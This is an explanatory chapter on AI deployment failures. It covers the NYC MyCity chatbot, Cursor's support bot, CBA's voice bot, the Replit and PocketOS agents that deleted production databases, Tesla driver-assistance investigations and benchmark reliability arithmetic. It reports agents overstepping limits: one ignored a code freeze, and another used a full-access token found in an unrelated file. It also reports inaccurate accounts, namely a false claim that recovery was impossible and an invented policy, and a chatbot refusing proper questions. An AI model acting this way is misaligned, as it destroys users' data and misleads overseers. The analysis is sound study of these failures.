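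The city also improved some answers and apparently restricted which questions the chatbot would take. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) later found that, in one review, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including who the mayor was. It refused to say where a restaurant could put its rubbish, then gave a detailed answer when the auditors repeated the question in the same words. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. Refusing a proper question does less harm than encouraging an employer to take workers' tips, but it makes the tool less useful.

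The technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Using all the questions, they calculated a rate of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred to report it as 71% of ratings, but annoyed users are probably more likely to leave one. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, which the office could have estimated by having experts grade a random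 sample of a few hundred.

City officials had assumed that a chatbot with access to the city's web pages would report the rules correctly and improve with time. When the auditors asked how the office had tested it, they received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, too vague to show whether anyone had looked for wrong answers. The agencies that enforce these rules could have written 50 questions with known answers in an afternoon, surely including one about the minimum wage. An ordinary acceptance test using those questions would have been enough to delay the launch.

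In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was almost two years after the first reports that it gave unlawful advice. It is not known how many businesses acted on that advice.

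### The support agent called Sam

Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, so its staff presumably knew that language models make things up. Even so, its customer support chatbot cited a policy that did not exist. In April 2025, Cursor began logging some users out when they switched computers. When one of them emailed support, the chatbot replied as "Sam" and described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

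Word spread on developers' forums. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, relayed reports that users were cancelling their subscriptions but did not say how many. Michael Truell, an Anysphere co-founder, apologised and said the company used AI as the "first filter" for support emails. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the real cause was a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

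The invented policy annoyed customers and could also have hidden the bug. People were writing in to report a fault, and the reply described it as intentional. Anyone who believed the reply had no reason to pursue the matter, so Anysphere's engineers would have had one fewer report to work from.

Calling the chatbot a first filter suggests that Anysphere expected it to pass difficult questions to a person. Truell gave no figures on how often it did so, or how often its answers were right. Anysphere could have limited the damage by letting the chatbot answer only from published policies and sending everything else to staff. A sudden run of emails about the same new problem should also have gone to staff, however good the chatbot's replies looked.

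Anysphere refunded the user who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies. Labelling is fairer to customers, who can now be suspicious of an odd answer, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers.

### Cutting jobs before the calls went down

An organisation can also be wrong about how much work a system will save, even if the system does its own task well. In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI "voice bot" on its customer phone line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what callers wanted and passed them to the right specialist. The bank also said it was automating simple queries. In July it announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant.

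The bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced the number of calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members. But staff told the union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payment.

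The bank told Information Age that its assessment of the jobs "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It was admitting a fault in the assessment, not in the bot, which may have sorted calls as intended. The union said management conceded that it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The union had a motive to make the bank look foolish, but its account fits the reversal better than the original claim of falling demand does.

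The bank had been using the bot for at most two months when it announced the cuts, and call numbers rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to a bot. It could have kept the 45 people until call numbers had stayed down for, say, six months. If the bot had worked as hoped, the delay would have cost a few months' wages.

Other companies have made similar reversals. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. In June 2026, Ford announced that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI quality-control tools hadn't performed as expected. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford vice president who admitted that the company had mistakenly thought AI plus Ford's design requirements would be enough to produce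 a high-quality product. Ford has kept the tools and credits its recent gains in quality to both AI and experienced staff.

Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, reports that rehiring after AI-related job cuts is nicknamed the "AI boomerang", but that it is hard to know how common it is. Companies that replace staff successfully are less likely to make the news. Illingworth mentions that IBM's human resources agent answers 94% of the queries it receives, and it would be a waste to have people answer all of those again.

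### Eleven warnings in capital letters

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from requests in plain English. SaaStr has published an account of what went wrong.

Software teams normally keep two databases. The production database holds the real data customers depend on, and the development database holds copies or dummy data that programmers can safely break. Replit's apps had a single database for both purposes, and the agent could change it directly. SaaStr had assumed that the preview version of the app was separate from the live one.

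Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. It made changes anyway, despite eleven warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count. After nine days of work, the agent ran some database queries that came back empty, and it responded by running commands that deleted the production database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

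When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He recovered the data by hand anyway (Fortune, 2025). The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and a language model can produce a confident answer without the relevant facts. This is a simpler explanation for the false reply than deception, which is what SaaStr's account calls it. When Lemkin asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it "panicked instead of thinking" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). That reply is also generated text, and it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

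The freeze failed because it existed only as text in the agent's input. An instruction makes some actions less likely but doesn't block them, and nothing in Replit's system checked the agent's actions against the instruction. The database carried out any command that came with valid credentials. If the agent's credentials had only allowed it to read the data, it couldn't have deleted anything, regardless of how it responded to Lemkin's all-caps instructions.

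Even an agent that almost always follows its rules can be dangerous over a long job. Suppose that when breaking a rule would seem to help with its task, the agent still follows the rule 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 63%, assuming the occasions are independent.

Lemkin also had better evidence than most people do before an accident, because each time he had to repeat the instruction to freeze, he learned that the last one hadn't worked. But the agent had been building his app for days, which probably made it seem dependable, and SaaStr writes that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

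Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to NDTV. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases and, by default, restricted the agent to the development one. It also made it easier to restore earlier versions, gave the agent access to the documentation, and added a planning mode in which users can discuss plans without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that the planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data more than any of the other changes, and they were standard practice in software long before AI agents.

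### The token in the wrong file

PocketOS, which sells booking and payment software to car rental firms, lost its production database even though its agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate test copy of the system. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, he was using Cursor, the coding tool from the Sam incident, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

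The agent ran into a problem with mismatched credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

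The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April.

Crane had assumed, without testing, that the token could only change web addresses, that his backups would survive a deletion, and that the agent would obey its safety rules. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, though Crane considered this warning buried. He had paid for the best model he could get, and Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop an agent from damaging production systems.

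After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. That account deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's talk of panic, but one of the rules it quoted is revealing. The rule banned destructive "git commands", which act on a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted a storage volume with a call to Railway's API, which isn't a git command. Any sensible engineer would see that the rule's purpose covered both, but whether a written rule works depends on the agent seeing that too.

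The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project. But he accepted that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the job needed. On either account, PocketOS didn't know what its token could do.

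A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent from reaching the production data. If PocketOS had also kept a recent backup with another company, it could have restored almost everything the same day. These measures don't depend on the agent's judgement and would have protected the company equally well from a careless employee.

Railway had its own safeguard for volumes that customers deleted in the dashboard. It waited 48 hours before erasing them, so customers could change their minds. When the command came through the API, Railway erased the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always simply carried out authenticated commands, because scripts and automated deployment tools relied on that. This made sense while a programmer had usually written the command in advance and knew its purpose. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions as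 well.

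## Why do drivers trust driver-assistance systems beyond their limits?

PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, before anyone could step in. Carmakers face the same problem at 65 miles an hour, so they rely on a person to keep watching. In Level 2 driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly and takes over whenever necessary. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

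The carmaker decides how much of the driving the car does, where drivers can switch the system on, and how the car checks that they are paying attention. The driver is the only person who can catch an error before it becomes a crash, but usually knows much less about the system than the carmaker.

### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented example. It combines cruise control that slows down behind other vehicles with Autosteer, which follows lane markings to keep the car in its lane. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work. Tesla advised drivers not to use Autopilot on slippery roads, for instance, but the car still let them turn it on there, as well as on non-highway roads with traffic lights and crossing traffic.

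Because a car can't directly measure whether its driver would notice a stopped lorry, it relies on signs that are easier to detect, such as small forces on the steering wheel that suggest someone is holding it. Some Teslas also have a camera facing the driver. If the car detects too little attention, it shows increasingly urgent warnings and eventually switches Autopilot off. But a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a text message.

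### What 956 crashes had in common

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first looked into Autopilot because of crashes at scenes with police and other emergency workers. It widened the inquiry in June 2022 into an investigation called EA22002, which covered about two million cars and closed in April 2024.

In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the investigators describe how they reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. They studied 446 of these in depth, using video and data from the cars. For the other 510, which happened between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts and had video or logs for only some. They set 489 of the 956 aside because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise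 unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- **Frontal collisions (211).** The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- **Loss of grip (145).** The car slid off course, often on a wet road.
- **Accidental override (111).** The driver turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realising it, while cruise control kept the car moving.

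NHTSA also reports 49 injuries from the frontal collisions. The true number is probably higher, because its table counts injuries only for the 143 of them that it studied in depth.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109 crashes.

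The data also covered drivers' actions in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either didn't brake or braked only in the last second, and in 78% the driver either didn't steer or steered only in the last second. In March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. That July, another Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, and someone died. NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers would have seen both hazards in time to avoid the crashes or make them less severe.

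These percentages describe crashes, so they can't be used to estimate how often people stop paying attention when Autopilot is on. A driver who looked up and braked in time isn't among the 135. But most of the drivers who did crash had enough time to act and didn't.

NHTSA found that drivers crashed while satisfying Tesla's checks for engagement, so passing the checks did not mean a driver was ready to brake. Drivers reacted late or not at all on every version of Tesla's hardware.

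### A lot of automation and little checking

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency blamed the combination of a system that made drivers more confident, because it was easy to switch on and took over a lot of the driving, and weak checks on whether they were still watching.

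NHTSA questioned other carmakers, tested their systems, and called Tesla an industry outlier. For example, when a driver turned the wheel, other systems paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the movement and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. A driver who wanted to give a cyclist more room had to steer against that resistance and then turn Autosteer back on. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from getting involved in the driving.

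The same design contributed to the accidental overrides. NHTSA studied 55 of these in depth. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver cancelled Autosteer, which left very little time for the driver to realise that the car had stopped steering.

The comparison covered the systems' designs more than their users, so it doesn't establish that drivers of other makes pay more attention. Any Level 2 system that works well most of the time will tempt people to trust it. Suppose a system misses an obstacle in its path once every 50,000 miles on average, and someone drives 12,000 miles a year with it. That driver has a 79% chance of seeing no misses in a year. Such a year would be consistent with the belief that the system always brakes, even though it would miss an obstacle about once every four years. Drivers who rely only on their own experience will usually overestimate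 a system like this, and automation complacency makes them less likely to be watching when it first misses an obstacle.

### The recall

Tesla issued a recall, numbered 23V838, on 12 December 2023. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and updated the cars' software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five changes:

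| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting under which steering also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after switching it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week ban after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
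| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

NHTSA doubted that this was enough. On the day it closed EA22002, it opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including crashes of all three earlier types. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

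Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it, and had sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA asks why Tesla hadn't made these part of the recall.

More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars as fixed, or 98.8%. That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it counts software installations and does not measure how drivers responded to the software.

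### Does driver monitoring reduce crashes?

The 20 crashes can't settle this question either way. They show only that the new software didn't prevent every crash. Reported crashes were less frequent after the recall. NHTSA's figures for the year to August 2023 include 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month, while 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall is between four and five a month. But this comparison is unreliable because the 20 came from a preliminary count, later reports may have added more, and owners received the new software at different times. The two figures also don't account for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

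In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles were driven each week with Autopilot on, both with and without the recall software, and how many warnings drivers received. The mileage data would let NHTSA compare crashes per mile before and after the software change. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had ever predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent.

Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of monitoring, because Tesla made several other changes around the same time. A one-week ban could also reduce crashes by keeping the least attentive drivers off Autopilot, without making anyone watch the road more carefully. The ban would still be useful if those drivers crash less when they drive by hand.

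NHTSA's EA22002 investigation is good evidence that weak monitoring lets drivers stay inattentive until they crash. Stricter monitoring would probably prevent some of those crashes. How many it would prevent depends on whether the car can detect that a driver has stopped watching, and whether the driver then responds within the few seconds left. The published findings don't include an estimate.

### Does the name matter?

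NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", writing that it suggests the driver isn't in control and "may lead drivers to believe" that the automation can do more than it can. Other carmakers mostly used words such as "assist" or "team". The name is defensible because airline pilots supervise their autopilots too, but most car buyers have never flown a plane and may not know this.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising for both Autopilot and its more advanced system, then sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability". Since May 2021, Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though none of the cars could do that. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated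 California State Law* (2025).

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026), and it kept both licences.

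Tesla is also suing to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV never showed that any Californian buyers were confused. Tesla says it repeatedly warns in its marketing and manuals that the cars need constant supervision. It also says nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings.

Tesla has a point about the evidence, at least for "Autopilot". Every driver in EA22002 was using a system with that name, so the crashes can't show whether drivers would have been more careful if Tesla had called it "Lane Assist". Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same description and warnings for a system, but a different name for it, and asking when it would be safe to look at a phone. A better experiment would put both groups in a simulator and measure where they looked. Neither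 NHTSA's criticism of the name nor the DMV's announcement of the ruling cites such an experiment.

The weakness in Tesla's argument is that drivers can see a warning without believing it. They read the warning, but they also see the car handle thousands of miles of road. If the product's name matches that experience and the warning doesn't, some people will treat the warning as a legal formality. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, hasn't always reinforced the warnings either. EVMagz, a trade site, reported that Musk said the latest version of Full Self-Driving allowed texting in some situations.

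Buyers could take the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" as a factual claim about the car they were paying for. In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas built between early 2019 and early 2023 have computers and cameras that aren't good enough for driving without supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for the feature. Tesla is more careful with investors, telling them in a footnote to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that the system requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous.

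Some of those buyers had filed a class action. Tesla argued that there was no proof that all of them had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the Ninth Circuit broke up the class in October 2026. Courts can do this without deciding whether an advertisement was true, so the ruling is more a practical victory for Tesla than an endorsement of its marketing.

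### A jury divides the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died and he was severely injured.

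McGee admitted that he was wrong to be distracted and settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, alleging that McGee had relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop when it detected something in the way. Tesla maintained that Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash and was never meant to replace a driver's attention.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

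Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported, so the verdict was not exactly a finding that Tesla's marketing fooled McGee. The marketing mattered for the punitive damages instead. WSHB, a law firm that looked at the case from the defence side, explains that the court let jurors consider it, along with testimony about the design and the warnings, when they decided whether Tesla had consciously disregarded known risks. Bloom also criticised the plaintiffs for taking some statements out of context.

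Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations in the lawsuit. Tesla had denied having certain data from the crash, but an independent researcher recovered it.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the $200 million punitive award would fall to about $128 million.

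Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But even when a driver is mostly to blame for a crash, the carmaker can have been reckless about the risk of many crashes, because it chose the same design for everyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) is concerned that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

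### When the driver is watching

Most of the Autopilot drivers in EA22002 had time to react. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also drives through junctions and makes turns, and some of its mistakes may happen too quickly for even an attentive driver to react.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had broken traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and no deaths. In six crashes, the car had entered a junction against a red light. Some of the cars had apparently stopped completely before driving on. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has good reason to think it has recognised the light, and may relax just before it drives into the junction.

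Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines. According to some, FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough time to step in, as well as why the cars made these mistakes. If drivers didn't have time, better monitoring won't fix the problem, because the carmaker has given them a job they can't always do.

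Many of the 58 reports are complaints from drivers, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there. By December 2025 the number of reports had risen to 80, according to EVMagz. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information that month, and in March 2026 Electrek said the investigation was still running. NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed or upgraded it since.

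A separate NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. FSD relies only on cameras to see the road, so Tesla built software to detect when conditions such as glare or dust impair them and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected the outcome of three of the nine incidents.

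These failures make it particularly hard for drivers to judge how far to trust the system. A driver can't know how well a camera works in low sun, and has to assume that the car will give a warning when the camera can't detect the road well. If no warning comes, the driver has no obvious reason to be more careful. In March, NHTSA moved this investigation to a more advanced stage, which *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars. In August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until late September to answer some of its questions.

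### Are Teslas safer with Autopilot on?

Tesla could accept all of NHTSA's findings about inattentive drivers and still argue that Autopilot saves lives. People also crash when they drive manually, and an investigation of crashes with Autopilot on can't count the crashes that Autopilot prevented. If Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, drivers who refuse to use it are making the opposite mistake of relying on it too little. NHTSA's investigation, EA22002, doesn't rule this out because it did not establish whether the same cars crash more often with Autopilot or without it.

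Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or a similar device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. The crashes that cars report to Tesla automatically are mostly of this kind. But NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. Comparing Tesla's figures with a national count of all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer than other cars, even if they crashed equally often.

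Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car can't send a report if it has no mobile signal or its antenna is broken. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's systems had never reported to the company. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

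Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't account for the difference in roads. Even if Autopilot had no effect on safety, it could seem more than twice as safe as driving without it because of where people use it. Suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of the miles with Autopilot are on highways, but only 40% of the miles without it are, the cars will average about 3.6 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.5 million without it. These numbers are invented, but highways do have fewer crashes per mile. A fair comparison would need the same models on the same kinds of road and in similar weather, with every crash counted the same way.

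Critics of Tesla can make the opposite error if they simply compare its crash count with those of other carmakers. Most other carmakers told NHTSA that they learn about crashes mainly when customers make a claim, so they probably miss many that a Tesla would have reported automatically. NHTSA thought this explained only part of the difference in crash reports. But it looked at the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible, rather than relying on a simple comparison of counts.

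Outsiders have much less information. Carmakers must report certain serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but the public sees only redacted versions. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving in the other direction. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal record in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in November.

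A record that a driver-assistance system was on before a crash doesn't show that the system caused it. When a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, Autopilot had been on, but federal investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

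## Why does a high test score not show that a system is reliable?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is an average over those tasks, just as miles per crash is an average over easy and hard roads. An agent that scores 80% completed 80 of every 100 tasks, but a buyer can't tell from the score whether it would complete the same 80 tomorrow, or how much damage it would do while failing the other 20.

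### Two agents that both score 80%

On a test of 100 tasks, a steady agent might always solve the same 80 and fail the other 20, while an erratic agent might have an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Both would score about 80% on a single run, which is all that agent benchmarks typically report.

If both agents take the test five times, the steady agent solves the same 80 tasks every time. The erratic agent's chance of solving a given task all five times is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, so it solves only about a third of the tasks on all five runs. But it solves almost every task at least once, because its chance of failing a given task all five times is only about 0.03%.

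Researchers use the name pass@k for the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k for the share that it solves in all of them. If the agent solves a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chances on that task are:

at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k runs = p^k

Averaging these over all the tasks gives pass@k and pass^k.

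| Agent | Score on one run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

These agents are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%, but the average alone isn't enough to work out where. Real agents fall in the middle. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives GPT-5 as an example on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

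Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how easily someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the useful number. An airline's refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and two customers with the same claim should get the same answer, so pass^k matters more.

Agents are not good at picking out their own best attempt. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes a study in which ten leading agents couldn't reliably identify which of several attempts had worked. A pass@k score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so a vendor that advertises one is describing its agent combined with a perfect checker, which the customer has to supply.

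### Fifty steps at 99%

An agent's job usually has many steps, and errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a job has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the job about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Like the driver whose car misses no obstacles for a year, a manager who watches the agent do 20 steps will probably see no mistakes (the chance is 82%).

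The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. If a new model cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate on the 50-step job rises from 61% to 95%.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that runs its code and gets an error message can fix the mistake, so 61% may be too pessimistic. But one mistake can also lead to others. In a 2025 study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks, but under 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interactions. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating themselves, even though they still had the information they needed.

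Each added requirement is another chance to fail, just as each added step is. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 met individual requirements for a trip far more often than it met all of them, which it did only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, raised that to about 10%. The best reported system reached about 65% with separate software to check its plans. These results are old, and current models can handle much longer jobs, but a job with 50 requirements still needs a far lower error rate on each one than a job with a single requirement.

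### Testing reliability separately

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure what the average test score leaves out. They took their approach from industries such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They divided reliability into four properties and tested 15 models for each.

| Property | Test | Result for newer models |
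|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent get the same result again? | Run every task five times | Little improvement |
| Robustness: does it cope with changes? | Make tools fail, change data formats, reword the instructions | Most cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes errors |
| Predictability: does its confidence show when it is right? | Ask it how confident it is after each task | Better calibration, mixed results at telling right answers from wrong ones |
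| Safety: how often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have a language model look for violations | Far fewer violations |

An agent's consistency of results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it solved the task. The overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent, with p = 0.8, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

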